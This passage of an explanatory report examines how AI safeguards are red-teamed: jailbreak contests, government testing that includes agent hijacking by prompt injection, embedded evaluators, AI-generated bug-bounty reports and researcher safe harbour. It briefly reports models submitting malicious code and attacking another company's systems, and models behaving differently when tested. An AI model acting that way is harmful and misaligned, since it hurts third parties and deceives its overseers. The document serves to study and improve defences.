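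For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, but this claim is too strong. The entrants had more information than most criminals, but they had only a few weeks and were competing for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. An attacker who stands to gain much more could keep looking until they found a better attack. The contest also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns.

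The artificial setting may also have made the agents easier to fool. In the coding scenarios, which the organisers built partly from real transcripts, 2.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.8% in the scenarios with simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues think the realistic conversations may have looked more like the models' safety training. They plan to use more real transcripts and tools in later rounds. Fredrikson says models on the public Arena now have their guardrails on, and Reflection AI reports that the $300,000 contest used production agent set-ups.

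More realistic contests are harder to enter. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people have joined Arena's online community, but Gray Swan has had to work to keep them engaged. The new platform therefore offers training certificates and beginners' challenges that stay open between contests. Gray Swan also invites the best performers to do paid testing. Some of this takes place in private arenas, where vetted people sign non-disclosure agreements and may attack models without guardrails.

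## Vetted experts with deeper access

Gray Swan's private arenas are a form of trusted red-teaming, where the company chooses its testers in advance. A company usually pays contracted testers for their time, whether or not their attacks work, while a bounty pays nothing for failed attacks.

How researchers are paid affects which attacks they can afford to try. Suppose an attack would take 100 hours to develop and has a 10% chance of working. With a $25,000 bounty, the attempt is worth $2,500 on average, or $25 an hour, and the researcher will probably earn nothing. A contractor paid $100 an hour would earn $10,000 whether or not the attack worked, and could spend some of that time writing up what failed. But a contractor who hopes for more work may be reluctant to embarrass the client.

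Vetted testers can also start earlier. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations use their own methods to test early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. For GPT-5, the areas tested included deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work. A company that learns about a flaw at this stage can fix it before releasing the model.

### Three months inside OpenAI's biological safeguards

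Britain's AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. ChatGPT agent came out that July and GPT-5 in August, so the institute had about two months with the safeguards before the first release and three before the second. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the testers received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
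- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse

OpenAI also switched off some of its protections during testing so that AISI could attack the others separately. For example, if a system has two filters that each miss one attack in 20, independently of each other, only one attack in 400 gets past both. Someone attacking the whole system then needs about 400 attempts on average to succeed once, while someone who can test each filter alone needs about 20 per filter, or 40 in total. The real saving is smaller, because a trick that beats one filter may make a message easier for the other to catch. But the tester also learns which filter is weak, so the company knows what to repair.

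Testers need to contain models that lack safeguards. In a July 2026 AISI test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though AISI reported that no harm resulted.

In the 2025 work, AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it between attacks, with meetings roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's engineering, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. OpenAI also used a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, partly by hand and partly with automated tools, to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

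Some of the most useful reports were about the system around the model rather than the model itself. AISI tested the complete product and found configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. Anthropic's switched-off classifiers were a similar gap. A tester who follows a message through the whole product has a fair chance of noticing this kind of gap.

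AISI could still find universal attacks near the end of this work, but by then they required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. This is plausible, but the test could not confirm it because OpenAI had disabled account bans to let AISI work faster. Whether a ban would come in time depends on how quickly and reliably OpenAI acts on its flags.

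According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. The announcement gives no before-and-after rates, so readers can't make the kind of comparison that Anthropic's figures for its four classifier designs allow. It also doesn't rank the dozen or so reports by severity. OpenAI says its other testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, slightly more than the estimated total for Anthropic's first bounty.

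### Two harmless flaws and a hijacked agent

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, attacked a different part of ChatGPT agent, its conventional software. It received early access to learn how the system worked, and later found two new security vulnerabilities by attacking the released product. At first they looked useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked their use.

The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

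This is the combination of AI and software attacks that Sinha and colleagues had found missing from published red-teaming. CAISI's team included specialists in each field, and it used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws.

Neither software flaw had any demonstrable impact when CAISI first examined it. A bounty hunter who depended on rewards might have stopped much sooner rather than spend more unpaid days on them, but CAISI's staff could keep going. The objection that AI flaws can't be fixed also seems not to apply to every attack that involves a model. OpenAI quickly broke this one by repairing the software in the chain, even if agents could still be hijacked.

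OpenAI later gave both institutes access to another model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to test its hacking abilities and safeguards, according to the company's description of its programme for cyber defenders. Government teams can draw on national security expertise that private contractors lack. But the agreements with OpenAI are voluntary, so the company could decline to share a model or a safeguard.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

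Both institutes mostly tested products just before or just after release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model miss too much, and gives three reasons. Some of the most serious risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

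This argument became more persuasive in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose during development, long before a final test could have caught it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea.

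Embedded evaluation is only partly red-teaming, because much of it concerns models that misbehave without an attacker and whether the company would notice. It still helps find adversarial failures, because evaluators may see the monitoring and safeguards that an attacker would have to defeat.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six people received company laptops, office space, internal tools and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

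Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

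Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. This removes one conflict of interest, though METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to do the work.

An early result shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that staffing amounts to roughly 1,100 hours.

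METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. The work began on 12 August, two months before that announcement, so it may have followed older terms. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust. They still cannot judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

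The same difficulty would have arisen if the assessment had been a search for vulnerabilities, because the details a company keeps secret about a working attack are often the ones another expert would need to check the finding.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included time for the company to fix findings before publication. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company. OpenAI may redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

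| Assessor | What it examines | Terms of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
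| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised "employee level" access and described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with selected tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

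Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems a fair reading of the terms. The terms may improve, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, using broader access, in early 2027.

The restriction on internal-only models is the hardest to reconcile with the purpose of embedding. Apollo's main argument for working inside companies was that serious risks can arise before release, but if Transluce finds such a problem in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can't publish the result. The unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Somebody other than the staff responsible for the model will therefore read them, but outsiders will have to trust the committee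 to act.

Apollo faces a different restriction. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps prevent Apollo from publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but a worrying comment from an engineer may never appear if the only other evidence is inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly emphasizes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

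Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work. That could be very useful to OpenAI, but the public should not treat it as an independent check like the other three.

METR had already tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents before these agreements. In October 2026 it reported that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks on the test with deep access. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a gap nobody could have found by attacking ChatGPT from outside. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR plans to assess the monitoring again.

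OpenAI has also given a security firm, Hacktron, wider access to its models so the firm can examine OpenAI's own systems. This is a more traditional kind of security work, with AI models as the tools.

### Few testers, chosen by the company

The embedded teams are small. Even if all six of Apollo's staff work full-time for four months, they will have about 4,000 hours, fewer than went into Anthropic's first bounty. They also have four broad questions to answer. A small team shares habits and blind spots, too. The lawyer from Melbourne who did well in Gray Swan's contests might not have made a company's list of approved experts.

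Companies can learn more from vetted experts and bug bounties by comparing their results. The counting method that Valasek and Miller borrowed from ecology for Jeeps would work here too. Suppose experts find 12 flaws in a safeguard, bounty hunters separately find 10, and three flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 3, or 40. The two groups have found 19 different flaws between them, which leaves about 21 undiscovered. The estimate would be rough. Both groups tend to find the easy flaws, which makes it too low, and it depends on someone's judgment of when two jailbreaks are the same. But a company would learn more from it than from either list alone, and could publish it without revealing any of the attacks.

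Expert testers depend on the company for approval as well as access. Each member of Transluce's embedded staff needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable when people will handle unreleased models. But a company could also use screening to keep out its critics, and an outsider would find that hard to detect.

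Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The daily work is similar, but METR lacks a regulator's authority because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank does not choose its regulator. Critics of the arrangement have cited conflicts of interest and failures in the auditing industry, and have called for stronger government regulation.

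Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is also no settled way to fund evaluation on a larger scale, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's team will red-team models and test their safeguards, so this partnership may do more to find adversarial failures than most of the others. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and it has less reason than METR to stay independent of AI developers.

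Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It will also report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare working conditions at different companies, even where they can't see the evidence.

Whether to delay publication should depend on the finding. When CAISI found a way to take over a user's session, waiting for the fix before publishing protected users. If an evaluator finds that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, publishing that gives attackers little help, and there is no patch to wait for.

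## When AI writes the reports: the strain on bounty programmes in 2026

A public bounty has to deal with reports from anyone, while the host of a vetted team receives a small number of reports that it has already agreed to read. Public bounties were manageable partly because a plausible report used to take hours to write. AI tools removed most of that effort, and in 2026 several well-known software bounties stopped paying, cut their rewards or closed to new reports.

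### curl stops paying

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its library runs in roughly thirty billion installations, including phones and cars. The project opened its bounty in April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026. In that time it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities, and finders received over $100,000, according to curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

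Stenberg mainly blamed "AI slop", meaning reports that an AI tool had made up and nobody had checked. Other reports had also got worse, and many people argued at length that their finding was critical without offering to help fix it. He hoped that ending payment would remove the incentive to invent flaws. But money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails.

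The false reports largely stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities. But AI tools were improving at the same time. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) said that the Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day over about two years, and that most of them were correct by early 2026.

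Some paying programmes still received many poor reports. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. Better tools probably improved the reports people sent to curl, and ending payment probably kept away many people who would not have checked their tools' output.

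### What a report costs to check

As an illustration, suppose that checking any report takes one hour.

| Share of reports that are valid | Hours of checking per valid finding |
|---|---|
| 15% | About 7 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |

If each report takes an hour to check and an analyst's hour costs $60, a programme in which 5% of reports are valid spends $1,200 on checking per valid finding, slightly more than curl's average reward. If only 1% are valid, it spends $6,000.

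The sender's costs are much lower than the company's. Suppose an AI tool can write a report for $1 and the smallest reward is $250. A report with a 1% chance of success is then worth $2.50 on average, so the sender has reason to submit as many as possible, even though the company spends 100 hours finding each valid one.

Maintainers can end up with more work even when a larger share of reports is valid. Suppose each report takes one hour to check and each real flaw takes ten hours to fix and announce. If 100 reports arrive and 5% are valid, maintainers spend 100 hours checking and 50 fixing. If 200 arrive and 15% are valid, they spend 200 hours checking and 300 fixing, so their total workload rises from 150 hours to 500.

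By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the nearly seven years it paid bounties for them, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Willison (2026) reports in *The pressure* that in May the team was already receiving more than one report a day and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before.

### Correct reports that nobody needs

Some correct reports are useless because someone else has already reported the same bug. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained in May of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to the kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Maintainers then spend their time forwarding messages and pointing people to fixes that already exist.

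Torvalds also argued that bugs found this way are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. If he is right, keeping such a bug private for weeks protects few users, because an attacker can run the same tool. A reward would also be poor value, since the maker may be paying to learn of the bug only a few hours before the next report arrives. Paying only the first finder could make matters worse by encouraging people to report bugs before checking them.

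At Pwn2Own Automotive, contestants often reported the same flaws as each other, which suggested that they were running out of easy ones to find. Duplicate reports from people who use the same AI tool don't support that conclusion, because their searches are not independent and a different tool might find new flaws.

### More real bugs than anyone can fix

The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. It gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that fixed the flaw. According to the fund's policy page, AI-assisted research had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. Node.js, a volunteer project with no budget for a bounty of its own, lost its bounty as a result. It was one of the projects whose report numbers had not risen during curl's worst year.

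curl's maintainers took no vulnerability reports at all in July. They felt immediate relief and went back to features they had neglected, according to Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. When they reopened in August, they feared a backlog, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, and they confirmed one (Stenberg (2026) gave the count in a weekly update).

The break also had risks. In October curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release, which it brought forward because of one flaw it rated high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. If the report of that flaw had arrived in July, it would probably have waited.

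Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of its submissions in recent years have been rated below high. Stenberg concedes that attackers have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but sees no way to avoid it.

Many of the problems AI tools now find are real but trivial. In November Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed three as not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought the service classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

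### GitHub and Google change their terms

GitHub, the code-hosting company, blamed a growing queue and too many reports that showed no real security impact. On 27 July 2026 it divided its bounty into a public programme and a permanent programme for invited researchers, with the rewards that GitHub (2026) lists:

| Severity | Public | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
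| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public programme previously paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To earn an invitation to the VIP tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium or seven low.

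In March, Google described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to its open-source programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes in places an attacker could not reach. Google began by requiring stronger evidence for some reports. It also stopped paying for some minor flaws.

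This was apparently not enough, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products under that programme, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It still accepts reports about the supply chain (how the software is built and distributed) and plans an update in early 2027, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google's separate bounty for AI products remains open.

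Google may be struggling with real flaws as well as false reports. GrapheneOS, a project that makes an Android-based operating system, says that flaws found by AI inside and outside Google have "completely overwhelmed" the company and affected its security fixes for Android. One of Google's own AI agents has found more than 500 cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, the type of flaw Sam Curry found at Tesla, in the company's web apps.

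Neither GitHub nor Google seems to have published how many reports it receives or what share are valid, so outsiders can't tell whether either had a problem as severe as curl's.

Companies will still pay for difficult work. Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of what they were, but still offers up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser. Kovacs reports that Google expects its total payments in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. OpenAI raised its top security rewards in November. Companies are paying less for flaws that a tool can find easily, which are also the ones beginners used to learn on.

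### Filters and newcomers

People often suggested that curl charge a fee for each report. A deposit refunded for valid reports would be fairer and would deter guessing. In the earlier example, where a report costs $1 and has a 1% chance of earning $250, a $2 deposit would make guessing unprofitable. For a $10,000 reward at the same odds, the deposit would have to be about $100. A student in a poor country might not be able to risk that, especially if triage staff sometimes reject good reports. Stenberg objected to the work of handling international payments and disputes, and expected a fee to keep out some people with real findings, but he has not ruled one out.

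GitHub instead uses a reputation threshold based on a researcher's record on HackerOne. Those who don't meet it get up to four initial submissions. A researcher whose reports are valid half the time has only a 6% chance of using up all four without a valid one. At a 15% validity rate, curl's average in its better years, that chance is 52%. The limit favours newcomers who check carefully, but it leaves them little room to learn from mistakes.

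curl found HackerOne's reputation system and settings insufficient against false reports. A threshold would also have done little about the queue in September, because most of it came from Aisle, an AI security firm that Stenberg's weekly letter of 5 September 2026 calls "our friends". Good researchers with good tools can overwhelm a project too.

Requiring a working demonstration is the fairest filter for newcomers because reports are judged on their content rather than their author's record. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research that meets this requirement, and asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw and a statement of its impact. For its Chrome and Android programmes, Google now prefers a brief report with a reproducer to a long explanation, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

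The requirement filters out invented flaws, but it no longer takes much effort to meet. Stenberg says AI tools often write good demonstrations, which used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job. A demonstration also doesn't show whether a flaw matters. Anthropic's 45 reports to curl came with reproducers, and most of the problems were real, but only five were vulnerabilities. Many of the flaws AI tools report to curl appear only with combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

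Invitation-only programmes reduce the queue most reliably, but without a public route for newcomers they depend on staff already knowing whom to invite. GitHub's public programme provides such a route, but it pays less. A newcomer who qualifies with four medium findings earns $8,000 for them, while an invited researcher would have earned $30,000 for the same work.

AI can also do the first round of triage. The Internet Bug Bounty still offers qualifying open-source projects free access to a HackerOne product that does this, but gives no figures for how well it works. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of valid reports and rejects 90% of invalid ones. If 1% of 1,000 reports are valid, staff have about 108 left to check. At an hour per report, they spend about 11 hours for each valid report they find, instead of 100.

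The filter would still wrongly reject one valid report in 20, however, and that report might well be one that didn't resemble earlier successes. Newcomers would also find it harder to challenge a wrong rejection than established researchers who know the staff. An easy way to appeal to a person, perhaps once a month for each researcher, would limit the damage. Senders could still run their reports through a similar filter and rewrite them until they passed.

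None of these filters gives maintainers more time to fix real bugs. Paying for repairs would help more. The Internet Bug Bounty did this with its 20% share, although its pause suggests that 20% was too little. When Google's open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product flaws, Google pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program as one alternative.

### Convincing transcripts

Some of these problems are worse for bounties on AI behaviour. A language model can easily invent a transcript in which another model gives a forbidden answer. But if the attack supposedly took place on the company's own service, the company can expose a fake fairly easily by looking up the conversation in its logs. It can also rerun the prompt automatically many times. curl's maintainers had no equivalent check for invented flaws and often spent a long time disproving them.

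Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgment, and with thousands of attempts a company has to leave most of it to an automated grader. If the grader wrongly accepts one harmless answer in 1,000, an automated attacker that makes 100,000 attempts will get about 100 false successes without finding a real jailbreak. An attacker that learns from the grader's scores may get more, because it can learn which harmless answers the grader accepts. Grading errors already affected Anthropic's public demo, where the attackers were people. Companies should have a person check apparent successes before paying a bounty or publishing a success rate.

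Duplicates are also harder to reject, because jailbreaks often have no patch to compare them by. An AI tool could turn one jailbreak into hundreds of working variants, and a programme that pays per prompt, as the 2024 DEF CON exercise briefly did, could have to pay for each one. It would be safer to pay once for a general weakness and treat the variants as evidence of how widespread it is.

Some companies may respond by narrowing their scope. When a user chooses to give an AI tool material that contains a prompt injection, GitHub now treats the attack as the user's responsibility, as with running untrusted code. This is reasonable when someone deliberately asks a tool to analyse a suspicious file. It makes less sense when an agent picks its own web pages or reads whatever arrives in an inbox, because the user never decided to trust each item. Google's AI bounty pays for some attacks through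 content the user didn't choose, such as a malicious calendar invitation.

### Whether companies still need paid human attackers

Anthropic's 2026 bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers gave a direct comparison between people and an automated attacker. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission on every question, and it took days instead of weeks.

The automated attacker reportedly needed only 1/235 as many requests as the human testers. That doesn't show how much cheaper it was, because the comparison leaves out the cost of developing and running it. Automated searches can be expensive, as OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing on GPT-5.6 suggest. Still, a company can rerun the same attacker on every new version of a safeguard, whereas it has to recruit and pay people each time.

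The comparison favoured automation because the task had fixed questions and answers that a program could score. People have found flaws outside their assigned task, such as the software errors that let forbidden text past Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's moderation. An automated attacker might also find such gaps if it could explore the whole product, but one built only to raise its score on a set of questions would gain little by searching for them.

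Less is known about whether automated attacks use new methods. An attack can score higher than every human attempt and still be a variation on a familiar method, so a count of wins doesn't measure novelty. Experience with software suggests that searches with the same tools tend to find the same flaws, and that a different approach can find more. Aisle says it found six curl vulnerabilities after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. A company that relies on a single automated attacker could therefore miss whole groups of weaknesses.

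People and automated tools also work well together, as the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifier showed. Nearly everyone who reports flaws to curl already uses AI, and as most human attackers start to do the same, comparing people with machines may become less informative.

Companies probably need fewer people to try variations on known jailbreaks, but they still need people to look for weaknesses that their tools miss. It would make sense for a company to run its automated attacker first, then pay people well for anything the tool did not find. The company would have to keep its list of earlier findings private, so researchers would need some assurance that it was not rejecting new attacks as duplicates. It could give an outside evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the bounty opened, and let the evaluator settle disputes.

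## Legal protection and shared reporting for people who find AI flaws

People who look for flaws without an invitation may be sued, even if their work is useful. In the United States, car researchers ran this risk under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Car software is copyrighted, so even a car's owner could break the law by unlocking the software to look for weaknesses.

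The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from section 1201. In October 2015, three months after the Jeep recall, the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research on vehicles, consumer devices and some medical implants (Federal Register, 2015). Researchers had to acquire the car lawfully, work in a controlled setting designed to avoid harm, and use what they learned mainly to make such vehicles safer or more secure. They also had to obey all other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

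General Motors, John Deere and several trade associations opposed the exemption for vehicles. Opponents argued that manufacturers often authorised outside research anyway, although GM did not open its own disclosure programme until the following January. They also warned that criminals could use published findings. The Department of Transportation worried that researchers might not understand how their work could affect a car's safety, or how hard it can be to deliver a remedy. The concern about remedies was fair, since Fiat Chrysler was posting USB sticks to Jeep owners that year to deliver a software fix.

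The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, found that software locks had hindered legitimate research. The exemption set no disclosure rule because opinion was sharply divided on when researchers should publish, but vehicle research had to wait twelve months so that regulators could prepare. The research exemption covered entertainment and telematics systems, which a separate exemption for car repairs left out. This mattered because attackers got into both the Jeep and the Model S through a touchscreen unit.

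The exemption doesn't protect researchers from the CFAA, so they still need the car maker's permission or its promise not to sue. Tesla promises to treat research that follows its policy as authorised under the CFAA, and not to bring a DMCA claim against a researcher who gets past a security mechanism without accessing any other code. Both promises cover only researchers Tesla has approved in advance, and the CFAA promise also requires a car registered for research or a Tesla energy product. Changing the software for research doesn't void a registered car's warranty, though Tesla won't cover damage the changes cause. Because the policy restricts research to the security mechanisms of certain components, it may not protect someone who studies how Autopilot's model interprets the road.

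### An account the company can close

A researcher testing a car can buy one and work on it in a garage, but someone testing ChatGPT or Claude has to use the company's computers, through an account the company can close.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much safeguard testing, including jailbreaking. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it banned payment cards and email addresses, making it hard to open a new account.

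Some researchers responded by choosing safer topics, such as text rather than images, or by telling only close contacts what they had found. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack without an account. Longpre and colleagues gathered these observations from informal conversations among people already doing such research, so the observations leave out anyone who gave up and don't show how common the problem is.

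It is also unclear whether tricking a model counts as hacking. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop that Georgetown and Stanford held for security specialists, lawyers and officials. Many CFAA offences require accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and many attacks on AI involve neither. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own account has permission to type there, and someone who puts tape on a road sign hasn't accessed a computer. But the CFAA also forbids causing damage, which it defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A court might decide that making a model misbehave with a prompt fits that definition.

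The workshop advised against a new law on hacking AI, because malicious attacks were probably already illegal under other laws and a new offence might cover too much. Musser and colleagues note that it is hard to tell an attack from ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses to avoid facial recognition. Waiting for the courts is sensible for lawmakers, but some researcher may have to be the test case. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against it, OpenAI has already alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

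In 2023 petitioners asked for a section 1201 exemption for research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs from generative AI. Opponents called the exemption premature and so broad that it might extend to Blu-ray players. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, supported it because some prompts might count as bypassing a digital lock and because academics said the law discouraged their work.

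In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused a proposed copyright exemption for AI security research but renewed the existing exemption for security research, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). The Register of Copyrights had concluded that the petitioners' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change. A Copyright Office official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). That December, the office clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 of the DMCA, as Alger (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*.

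The Register's reasoning seems right. An exemption can defeat a lawsuit, but it can't reopen an account.

### Two promises instead of one

The safe harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues asks AI companies for two promises. In the legal one, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers under the DMCA, to treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, and to waive any terms of use that forbid it. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The researcher would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

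Under the technical promise, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It could also let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

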